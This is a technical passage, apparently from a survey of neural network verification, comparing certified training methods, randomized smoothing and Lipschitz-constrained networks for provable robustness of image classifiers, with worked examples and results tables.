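With two classes, a margin of 2.5 gives a loss of 0.08 and a margin of −1.5 gives 1.70.

Ideally, training would minimise the largest loss in the perturbation set, but finding that loss is as hard as verification. Adversarial training minimises the loss at an input found by PGD, written L_adv, which can only underestimate the worst case. Pure interval training replaces each margin with its lower bound m̲ⱼ from interval bound propagation:

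L_ver = ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−m̲ⱼ)).

This can only overestimate the worst case, so the true value always lies between L_adv and L_ver.

The small network used earlier to explain bounding methods has the margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the square [−1, 1]². Its smallest margin on the square is 0.5, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.47. Interval bounds guarantee only a margin of at least −1.5, which gives an L_ver of 1.70.

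Now suppose that training can change the weight of x₂, so that the neurons receive x₁ + s·x₂ and x₁ − s·x₂. The interval bound on the margin becomes 0.5 − 2s, but the true minimum stays at 0.5 for every s from 0 to 1. Changing s within this range therefore does not lower the adversarial training loss. Interval training reduces s, and once s is below 0.25, interval bounds alone prove robustness.

The example also shows why interval training lowers standard accuracy. The input x₂ reaches the margin through two neurons, and its effects cancel when both are active. Interval bounds do not capture this cancellation and include both effects at full size, so training suppresses x₂. At s = 0 the network no longer uses x₂, even if x₂ would help to classify other inputs. An image network has many such paths from pixels to margins, and interval training penalises both useful and harmful ones.

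### Raising ε gradually

Interval bounds on an untrained network can be very wide. If half-widths grow fivefold per layer, as in the earlier illustration, six layers turn an ε of 2/255 into a half-width of more than 120. The loss is then a poor measure of how the network classifies the images.

Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε slowly from zero. Their loss, as Kaulen and colleagues restate it, also moves gradually from ordinary training to interval training:

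κ·L_clean + (1 − κ)·L_ver.

L_clean is the loss on the unchanged image, and κ falls from 1 to 0 while ε rises. The original schedule took hundreds of epochs (passes through the training images). Later methods shortened it by starting from smaller random weights and penalizing the growth of the intervals.

Current schedules begin with a few warm-up epochs on L_clean alone. ε then grows exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly for the rest. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma trains for 160 epochs, including one of warm-up and 80 of ramp-up. The final training ε can be larger than the one used for verification, which often raises certified accuracy but lowers standard accuracy.

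### Mixing an attack loss with an interval loss

MTL-IBP, the method behind the networks in VNN-COMP's certified training benchmark, minimises a weighted sum:

L_MTL = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_ver.

Each training step runs an attack and an interval computation on the same images. Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives pure interval training. In the small example, with s = 1, the loss is 1.09 for α = 0.5 and 0.48 for α = 0.004. De Palma uses these weights for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 2/255, respectively. Even a weight of 0.004 can matter in a deep network, where L_ver may be far larger than L_adv.

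A low value of L_MTL is not a proof, so a verifier still has to check the network after training.

Three other methods also combine different kinds of bound or loss:

- CC-IBP averages the margins instead of the losses. With α = 0.5, the example's margins of 0.5 and −1.5 average to −0.5, for a loss of 0.97.
- SABR computes intervals over a smaller box, with half-width τε for some τ below 1, placed near the attack's result but inside the perturbation set.
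- CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden neurons and CROWN's tighter backward bounds for the output. It can shift towards pure intervals during the ramp-up.

### The methods after equal tuning

Most publications compare one hand-tuned network per method, which can favour whichever method received more tuning. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods equally on three benchmarks. For each method and benchmark, an optimiser tried 300 configurations of schedules, loss weights and other settings, searching for networks whose standard accuracy could not rise without lowering certified accuracy, or the reverse. Verifying every network fully would have taken too long, so the search used IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN to measure certified accuracy. α,β-CROWN then verified a selection of the best networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

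The table compares results for some of these networks with those from CTBench, an earlier benchmark that tuned the methods by grid search. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset, ε | Method | Standard, CTBench | Certified, CTBench | Standard, retuned | Certified, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 69.18 | 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 76.33 | 60.94 |
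| | SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 80.15 | 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 79.87 | 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 | 32.59 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 | 35.34 | 56.06 | 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 54.18 | 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 | 19.82 | 32.12 | 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 | 22.14 | 30.82 | 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 | 20.96 | 42.10 | 27.42 |
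| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 27.73 | 39.75 | 30.67 |

At ε = 2/255, adding an attack loss greatly improves both standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, pure interval training (IBP), which dates from 2018, certifies as many images as MTL-IBP and is only about three points behind in standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large ε has stalled. The older methods also seemed weaker than they were, partly because they had been poorly tuned. IBP and CROWN-IBP did better when they kept some weight on L_clean for longer, which later work had stopped doing.

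The gains at 2/255 depend on branch and bound. For an earlier MTL-IBP network, incomplete verification proved robustness on 51.35% of the images, and complete verification proved it on 63.24%. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%. This difference is consistent with the weights De Palma uses. At 8/255, α = 0.5 makes training strongly favor bounds that are tight enough to verify without splitting. At 2/255, α = 0.004 puts much less weight on such bounds, so verification relies more on splitting.

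Verifying the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took an average of 47 seconds per image on a GPU, or more than five days for a whole test set, compared with 7 seconds per image for networks from pure interval training. A few difficult images took up most of this time. Lowering the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks from 1,311 to 208 hours and barely changed which networks came out best.

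These accuracies are probably higher than they would be on new images. As in most earlier work, the settings in the main experiment were chosen by their results on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search but chose the settings using images held out from the training set, the trade-offs on the test set were worse in nearly every case. Each proof is still valid, but the share of images with a proof is inflated.

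### Why looser bounds can train better

Researchers have often found that training with tighter bounds produces worse networks, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case. De Palma attributes the success of interval bounds, which are looser, to their relative smoothness and continuity, meaning that a small change in the weights tends to change the bound only a little.

A single neuron shows how a tighter method can lack this property. Suppose its input is x + b, where x lies between −1 and 1 and training can change b. For every b from −1 to 1, the smallest value of ReLU(x + b) is 0, and so is the interval lower bound. A common rule gives CROWN's lower line slope 1 if u > −l and slope 0 otherwise, where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input. When b increases from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope changes from 0 to 1 and CROWN's lower bound drops from 0 to −0.99.

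Training follows the local gradient, which does not reflect the jump. Once b is positive, the bound is b − 1, so training raises b further, even though a small step back below zero would restore the bound at once.

Looser bounds do not always give better results. In the table, CROWN-IBP certifies about five points more than IBP at 2/255 and about one point less at 8/255. Its best configurations kept more weight on the CROWN bounds at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255. A tight bound can help if training can optimise it, and De Palma cites recent work that tries to make tight bounds easier to optimise.

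### Six networks and their timeouts

Ladner and colleagues report on six networks trained with MTL-IBP, from which VNN-COMP 2026 drew a set of 60 tasks. Three use CNN-7, the standard design in this field, which has five convolutional and two fully connected layers. The other three use a wide version with twice as many filters in each convolutional layer. Judging by the layer sizes, the standard network has about 230,000 ReLU neurons on CIFAR-10 and the wide one has about 460,000.

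α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last two columns follow from the reported figures, and all values are percentages of the test images.

| Dataset, ε | Network | Standard | Certified | Timeouts | Range for robust accuracy | Correct but not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04–72.62 | 10.92 |
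| | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28–74.61 | 10.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49–36.83 | 20.36 |
| | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60–35.92 | 21.82 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 27.81–30.17 | 11.04 |
| | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 28.35–32.36 | 9.53 |

The ranges depend on how the timeouts were counted. Ladner and colleagues give them as a share of all 10,000 images, not only of the correctly classified ones. The verifier should never time out on a misclassified image, because the image is its own counterexample. The upper end of each range is therefore the certified accuracy plus the share of timeouts. This assumes that the verifier found a counterexample for every remaining image, which the competition report does not state outright. If some runs ended without an answer for another reason, the upper ends would be higher.

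At 2/255, the wide network labels 183 more CIFAR-10 images correctly than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN certifies 576 fewer and times out on 775 more. The number of correctly labelled images with a counterexample is almost the same, at 1,076 for the wide network and 1,092 for the standard one. The wide network's lower certified accuracy therefore comes from timeouts, and there is no sign that the network is less robust.

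Because the ranges overlap, either network could be the more robust one. If the same share of timed-out images is robust for both, the wide network is more robust whenever that share exceeds 74%. But the shares may differ, because the larger network may also time out on easier images. The wide network's timeouts alone used almost 400 hours of computing.

Experiments by Kaulen and colleagues with a 300-second limit don't settle the question either. Wide networks offered very good trade-offs at 2/255, but more than half of the best SABR networks were standard ones. The researchers caution that a short limit may favour smaller networks.

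Width has much less effect on timeouts at 8/255, where both networks time out on about 1.3% of images. Stronger interval training would explain this, although Ladner and colleagues do not report the values of α. The ranges of the two networks overlap at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet as well.

A range is still enough for some comparisons. If all the remaining cases have counterexamples, the standard TinyImageNet network is robust on at most 30.17% of the test images. The retuned MTL-IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 30.67% at the same ε, so it is robust on more of them. This difference of half a percentage point is about as much as repeated training runs can vary, so it doesn't establish which training method is better.

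### Learning from an adversarially trained network

Adversarially trained networks usually have higher standard accuracy than certified ones and withstand attacks better, but verifiers can prove little about them. De Palma tries to transfer some of their strengths through knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is an adversarially trained CNN-7, and the student has the same architecture.

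The student imitates the teacher's features, the values in the last hidden layer. For each feature i, the method computes a range [lᵢ, uᵢ] by averaging the student's value under attack with its two interval bounds. It then adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss:

β·Σᵢ max{(lᵢ − tᵢ)², (uᵢ − tᵢ)²},

where tᵢ is the teacher's value on the unchanged image and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a student feature equals 2 under attack and has interval bounds of 0 and 6. With α = 0.5, the range is [1, 4]. If the teacher's value is 3, the two squared distances are 4 and 1, and the penalty for this feature is 4β. The student can reduce it by moving closer to the teacher or by narrowing its own interval.

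The resulting method, CC-Dist, improved most results. The table gives averages over six training runs, in percent. Accuracy under attack means accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image.

| Dataset, ε | Method | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83 | 69.03 | 63.51 |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 |
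| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13 | 36.06 | 34.89 |
| | CC-Dist | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31 | 30.00 | 26.45 |
| | CC-Dist | 43.86 | 32.30 | 27.61 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41 | 16.75 | 13.56 |
| | CC-Dist | 28.62 | 18.35 | 14.12 |

Certified accuracy rises by about one point or less, and at ε = 8/255 the gain is too small to distinguish from chance. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this ε. A teacher trained without attacks gave worse results, so the benefit does not come from imitation alone.

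ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, so each image has only about a twelfth as many values as a 224 by 224 one. It is the largest dataset in these experiments, with 1.28 million training images and 50,000 for evaluation. Training took about four days on one GPU, and verification took about 12 days. The best network's robust accuracy lies between 14.12% and 18.35%, so a perfect verifier could raise the lower figure by only about four points. Most of the shortfall comes from the network itself, which correctly labels fewer than 29% of the unchanged images.

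### The price of a proof

De Palma's teachers have the same design and training images as the students, so comparing the two shows what is lost by making a network verifiable. The next table compares one student from each benchmark with its teacher. Branch and bound takes so long on the teachers that the certified column covers only the first 500 evaluation images.

| Dataset, ε | Network | Standard | Under attack | Certified, first 500 |
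|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| | Student | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| | Student | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 |
| | Student | 43.78 | 32.30 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30 | 25.34 | 0.0 |
| | Student | 28.17 | 17.87 | 5.6 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student's standard accuracy is 6.7 points lower than its teacher's, and its accuracy under attack is 2.6 points lower. At 8/255, its standard accuracy is 23 points lower, which would be hard to accept in most applications. On ImageNet64, the student loses 12 points of standard accuracy, almost a third of the teacher's accuracy.

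The teachers may well be more robust than their students. The results place the CIFAR-10 teacher's robust accuracy at 2/255 anywhere from about 1% to 73%. The student's range is only about six points wide, but its upper end is below the teacher's. Certified training therefore allows robust accuracy to be estimated more precisely, but may also reduce it.

The certified column is useful for comparing a teacher with its student, but it is not an estimate of certified accuracy on the full set. The TinyImageNet student's certified accuracy of 32.6% is higher than its accuracy under attack on all the images, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same images. On ImageNet64, the first 500 images are unusually hard, since CC-Dist certifies about 14% of the full set.

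Making networks verifiable may also reduce their performance more than these teacher-student pairs suggest. The teachers are seven-layer networks, chosen because they produced good students, and larger adversarially trained networks would probably do better under attack. De Palma hopes that teachers with more capacity will improve the students too, but the experiments do not test this.

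## Certificates for full-size ImageNet classifiers: random noise and Lipschitz bounds

Even on ImageNet64's reduced images, De Palma's best certified accuracy was 14%. Two other methods can handle full-size photographs and networks with hundreds of millions of parameters. Randomized smoothing has the network classify many copies of an image with random noise added, then certifies the most common answer. Lipschitz certification limits how fast a network's scores can change as the image changes. According to De Palma, both work best for Euclidean distance, so most of their results use a different perturbation set from the pixel boxes in earlier sections.

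### The smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing takes any classifier f, the base classifier, and builds a new classifier g from it. To every value of an image x, it adds an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that f gives most often to such noisy copies:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + δ) = c), where δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

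Let A be this class and p its probability. If p is above ½, g gives the same answer for every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16.

To see why, suppose an attacker moves x by a vector v of length r. The noisy copies then follow the same normal distribution, shifted by v. The proof uses nothing about f except p, so it must allow for the worst classifier that has this p. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, the worst classifier answers A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v and something else on the other side. This boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x in the direction of v. After the shift, the remaining distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − r, and the probability of A is

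Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above ½ as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a shift of length 0.5 lowers the probability of A from 99% to 91% at worst.

The argument treats f as a black box. It needs no bounds on hidden neurons and no relaxation, so it holds for any number of layers and any activation function.

The formula is called the two-class bound because it assumes that all the remaining probability, 1 − p, could belong to a single other class. If q is an upper bound on the probability of every other class, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). When A has a probability of 40% and no other class exceeds 10%, this radius is 0.51σ, while the two-class bound gives no certificate. Most implementations still use the two-class bound because it requires estimating only one probability.

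The first guarantees for smoothed classifiers came from differential privacy, a theory developed to protect individuals' data (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*). *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the radius above, which is tight because the classifier with the flat boundary changes its answer at exactly this distance. According to *Position* (2025), such worst-case arguments have given the best certificates of the approaches it compares.

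### Sampling and the 3.8σ ceiling

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it. It first classifies a small number of noisy copies, often 100, to choose the candidate class A. It then draws n fresh copies and counts the number k that f labels A. The certifier uses k and n to compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which exceeds the true p with probability at most α. The radius formula uses this lower bound in place of p.

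If all n copies receive the label A, the lower bound is the value of p for which pⁿ = α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001,

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, and R = 3.81σ.

The number of samples limits the radius this procedure can certify, however robust the classifier is. The maximum is 3.20σ with 10,000 samples and only 4.35σ with a million. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples, all assigned the same class.

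The alternative is to raise σ, which makes the images harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically changes each pixel value by half the full brightness range. The noise added to a 224 by 224 colour image then has a Euclidean length of about 194, while the certified radius is at most 1.9.

Because the certifier relies on samples, it can issue a false certificate, which a sound verifier never does. With α = 0.001, the chance of overestimating p is at most one in 1,000 per image, and the chance that at least one of 100 certificates rests on an overestimate is at most about 10%. An overestimate does not mean that an adversarial example exists, since most classifiers are more robust than the worst case in the proof. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, still consider this error rate unacceptable for security-critical uses, and add that lowering it would take far more samples. When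 the votes are unanimous, however, reducing α from one in 1,000 to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius.

The certificate applies only to g, so a system that uses f without noise gets no guarantee. A system that uses g has to approximate it by a vote among f's predictions on noisy copies of the input, and the usual procedure abstains when the vote is too close.

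Certification typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 network evaluations per image, according to Lin and colleagues. At an assumed 1,000 evaluations per second, 100,000 evaluations take 100 seconds, so certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 58 days. Researchers therefore usually test at most 1,000 images.

Lin and colleagues propose a faster method that approximates the network's response to noise by a linear function, derives an approximate distribution of the class probabilities, and samples from that distribution without running the network again. They report a speedup of up to 494 times on small devices and say that the method keeps the formal guarantee. However, they compute their confidence bound from samples of the approximate distribution, so it accounts for sampling error but not for the error of the linear approximation, which could be considerable for noise this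 strong.

### Removing the noise before classification

A classifier trained only on clean images often fails on such noisy copies, which makes p small and the certificates weak. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead placed a denoising network in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The proof still holds because the two networks together can serve as f.

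Carlini and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, so they have already learned to handle noise of many strengths. At step t, the model expects an image of the form

√ᾱ·x + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε,

where ε is standard normal noise and ᾱ falls as t increases. The method picks the step at which √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) is closest to σ. For σ = 0.5, that means ᾱ = 0.8. It scales the noisy image by √ᾱ to match, and the model then estimates the noise and removes it in one go. Running all the steps would take longer and accumulate errors. In the ImageNet version, which *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes, the diffusion model worked on images of 256 by 256 pixels, and the classifier had a standard accuracy of 88.6% on its own.

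If the model estimates the noise as ε̃, the denoised image is x + σ(ε − ε̃), so σ multiplies any error in the estimate. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the classifier to handle these errors. They draw random noise, adjust it by gradient steps to make the denoised image harder to classify, and train on the result.

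With strong noise, the denoiser sometimes produces an image of another class, and training on it with the original label teaches the classifier to mislabel such images. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024), Jang, Kim and colleagues address this by leaving out denoised images that the classifier no longer assigns to the original class. On ImageNet, their method reached 39.4% certified accuracy at radius 2.0, compared with 29.5% for Carlini and colleagues' method, while updating only 1% of the classifier's parameters.

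### From Euclidean distance to pixel changes

Because a corner of a max-norm box with n values is ε√n from its centre, a certificate with Euclidean radius R covers every change of up to R/√n per value. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and √n is 388. A radius of 0.5 then guarantees

0.5/388 = 0.00129, or 0.33/255.

This is a third of one brightness step. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps, so the original is the only such image in this box.

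A Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 includes images in which a single value changes by 127 steps, and images in which 16,256 values, about a ninth of the total, each change by one step. To include a one-step change to every value, the radius must be at least 1.52.

The factor √n makes large pixel boxes impractical to certify on full-size images. There, ε = 8/255 requires a radius of 12.2. Because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range. On CIFAR-10, the same ε requires a radius of 1.74 and a σ of only 0.46.

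Changing the kind of noise does not help in general, because the worst-case limit that Awasthi and colleagues cite applies to smoothing methods as a whole. The conversion also gets worse with dimension for norms between the Euclidean norm and the max-norm. For p above 2, the p-norm (the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes) loses a factor of n^(1/2 − 1/p), which is about 20 for p = 4 on a full-size image. The sum of absolute changes causes no loss, because it is never smaller than the Euclidean length.

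The low-dimensional structure of real images also allows stronger noise. If r of n directions are enough to represent the images, a certifier can add noise only in those directions and make it √(n/r) times as strong without increasing its total length. On CIFAR-10, Awasthi and colleagues used 200 directions per colour channel, which allowed noise about 2.3 times as strong. Among networks with a certified accuracy of at least 35% at radius 1.0, the best standard accuracy rose from about 50% to about 65%.

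### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

If the margin is m and changes by at most K per unit of Euclidean distance, the certified radius is m/K, as in Leino's two-dimensional example. With several rival classes, the certifier computes this radius for each and takes the smallest.

Suppose the vector of all scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The margin is the difference between two scores, and it changes fastest when one falls and the other rises by 1/√2 each per unit of input change, so the margin's Lipschitz constant is K = √2. A margin of 0.7 then gives a certified radius of 0.49. The certificate is deterministic and needs only one evaluation of the network, with no sampling.

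Finding K is the difficult part. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a safe upper bound, but it can be very loose. For example, one layer might double x₁ and halve x₂, and the next might halve x₁ and double x₂. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. Over dozens of layers, this looseness can make every certified radius too small to be useful.

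The remedy is to build the network from layers that preserve distances. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any length, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, and the product of these constants is 1 at any depth. The activation function must not increase distances either. ReLU meets this condition, but it shrinks many distances by setting negative values to zero, which tends to reduce the margins. LipNeXt, a network by Hu and colleagues, instead takes the absolute value of three quarters of the entries and leaves the rest unchanged.

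An ordinary training step would change an orthogonal matrix into one that is no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt therefore updates each matrix by multiplying it by a rotation, which preserves the property. An exact rotation requires the exponential of a matrix A,

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

which takes a lot of computation. Training steps in large networks are small, so the first few terms are enough. For a rotation by 0.03 radians in the plane, stopping after A²/2 changes lengths by about one part in ten million. These errors add up, so after each pass through the training data Hu and colleagues reset every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

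The network must also combine information from different parts of the image, which most image networks do with convolutions or attention. Attention has no simple Lipschitz bound. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, and the image wraps around at the edges. Such a filter just shifts the channel. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all channels gave 79.0%, possibly because the network then lost information about where features were.

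### Results on ImageNet

Hedayatnia et al. and Hu et al. each claim that their method has the best results so far. The max-norm column gives each radius converted for a 224 by 224 colour image, although Hu et al. do not state their image size. Accuracies are in percent.

| Method | Euclidean radius | Max-norm change covered | Standard | Certified | Evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
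| Denoised smoothing | 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 79 | 74 | 10,100 |
| | 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 79 | 64 | 10,100 |
| | 1.5 | 0.99/255 | 79 | 56 | 10,100 |
| | 2.0 | 1.31/255 | 68 | 40 | 10,100 |
| | 3.0 | 1.97/255 | 68 | 29 | 10,100 |
| LipNeXt | 36/255 (0.14) | 0.09/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 1 |
| | 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 41.0 | 22.4 | 1 |

The smoothing results come from only 100 images, so each percentage point is one image and the standard error is up to five points. At radius 0.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues report 74% for their method and 68% for Carlini and colleagues' method with ordinary fine-tuning. At radius 2.0, their method reaches 40%, which is one point higher than Carlini and colleagues' method and practically the same as the 39.4% that Jang and colleagues had already reported.

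Hedayatnia and colleagues used noise of σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. With 10,000 samples, σ = 0.5 can certify a radius of at most 1.6, so the rows for radii of 2.0 and above must come from σ = 1.0, which also explains their lower standard accuracy. Near the limit, almost all the noisy copies must receive the same label. For a radius of 1.5 at σ = 0.5, at most three of the 10,000 copies may receive a different label, and 56 of the 100 images still met this requirement.

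LipNeXt's two rows are separately trained networks with two billion parameters each. At radius 1.0, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is eight points higher than that of LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters. At radius 36/255, BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 37.6% when trained on ImageNet alone and 40.7% with additional generated images. LipNeXt, with more than 20 times as many parameters, reached 41.2% without generated images, which is 3.6 points above BRONet's first result but only half a point above its second.

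Size does help within the same design. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1.0, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Deepening a narrower version from 32 to 128 layers added only 0.6 points. The gain from width is consistent with Leino's argument that tight Lipschitz certificates need extra capacity, but wider networks also classify unchanged images better.

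At radius 1.0, smoothing certifies 64% and LipNeXt 22.4%. Sampling error cannot explain such a large gap. Pretraining may explain part of it, because the smoothed classifier combines a pretrained diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a pretrained classifier with 87 million.

LipNeXt certifies an image much faster than smoothing, which needs 10,100 passes through both of its networks. Hu and colleagues give training times but no certification times. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports certification times of milliseconds per input for much smaller networks on an ordinary processor. It also shows that rounding errors can invalidate Lipschitz certificates.

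### Comparisons with bound propagation

A certified accuracy at Euclidean radius 1.0 cannot be compared directly with one at ε = 1/255 in the max-norm, because neither perturbation set contains the other on a full-size image. The Euclidean ball allows one pixel value to change by 255 steps, far more than the single step allowed by the max-norm box. But the box allows every value to change by one step at once, which gives a Euclidean length of 1.52, outside the ball. Either certificate can be converted to the other norm, but the resulting guarantee is usually much weaker. A proof for ε = 1/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 1/255, or 0.004, since the whole change could fall on one value.

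On CIFAR-10, √n is only 55, and the conversion from Euclidean radii gives boxes close to the usual ε = 2/255:

| Method | Original guarantee | Max-norm change covered | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist with branch and bound | max-norm, 2/255 | 2/255 | 81.59 | 64.43 |
| Denoised smoothing | Euclidean, 0.5 | 2.30/255 | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| LipNeXt with generated training images | Euclidean, 108/255 | 1.95/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 |

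These figures are roughly comparable. The smoothing result, measured on 500 images, has a certified accuracy within sampling error of De Palma's, and it covers a full Euclidean ball that contains a slightly larger box than De Palma's. But its guarantee is probabilistic, and its standard accuracy is lower. LipNeXt has by far the highest standard accuracy, with 512 million parameters and extra training images that the network behind De Palma's result did not have.

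The comparison on ImageNet is weaker. Smoothing's 40% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 also implies at least 40% at ε = 1/255, even for images of 256 by 256 pixels, where the radius covers 1.15/255. De Palma's 14.12% on ImageNet64 is for the same ε, but the images are smaller, the guarantee is deterministic and the network has only seven layers, so the difference does not show which certification method is better. LipNeXt's ImageNet results cover less than one brightness step per value and have no useful max-norm equivalent.

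## Proofs about changes that happen to real images

Most pixel boxes in verification benchmarks let every value in an image move by a few brightness steps, independently of its neighbours. Real images rarely change this way. When a cloud covers the sun, all the pixels darken together, and when a camera turns, edges move across the image. Everyday changes are also much larger. Brightening a photograph by 10% moves its lightest pixels by about 25 steps, so a box that contains the brighter image needs an ε of about 25/255. The CIFAR-10 networks discussed earlier had certified accuracies of only about 35% even at 8/255.

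Pixel boxes are still useful when an attacker can edit an image file, because the attacker can change each value separately and a proof over the box covers every such edit within ε. A box also takes only one number to define and needs no model of weather or cameras, so researchers can easily compare verifiers on it. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) accepts the security argument, but adds that in many other applications changes such as those caused by weather matter more, and that simple equations often cannot describe these changes.

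*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas et al., 2025) tested pixel boxes on real driving footage, using 3,143 selected dashcam frames with 230,400 values each. One network detected red lights and cars in front, and another chose between braking and accelerating. The aim was to prove that pixel changes could not make the two networks' outputs break the rule that the car must brake for a red light or a car in front. Interval bounds proved this for 96.82% of the test frames at ε = 0.00001, 82.64% at 0.0001, 6.21% at 0.0005 and none at 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness step if values run from 0 to 1. Both networks were trained normally, which tends to leave interval bounds loose, and Manginas and colleagues expect certified training to allow substantially larger perturbations.

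### Putting the cause before the classifier

A change that affects thousands of pixels may have a single cause, such as the angle of the camera. A verifier can search over the cause instead of the pixels. Researchers set this up by placing a function G in front of the classifier f. G turns the cause z into an image, which becomes an intermediate layer of the combined network f(G(z)). The verifier checks this network over a range of z.

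Suppose brightening adds the same number b, between −0.1 and 0.1, to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A neuron's weighted sum then changes by b times the sum of its weights. If the weights all have size 1/√3,072, and half are positive and half negative, they add up to zero and the neuron's input does not change. In a pixel box with ε = 0.1, the same input can shift by up to 5.5. The neuron is therefore stable under brightening but very likely unstable in the box. If all the weights had the same sign, brightening could also shift the input by up to 5.5.

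A single cause also makes an exact answer easier to compute. Take the small network from the explanation of bounding methods, with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and suppose that a cause s between −1 and 1 produces the input (s, 0.5). The neurons receive s + 0.5 and s − 0.5, which change sign at s = −0.5 and s = 0.5. Between these points the margin is linear, so its minimum must lie at a breakpoint or at an end of the range:

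| s | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

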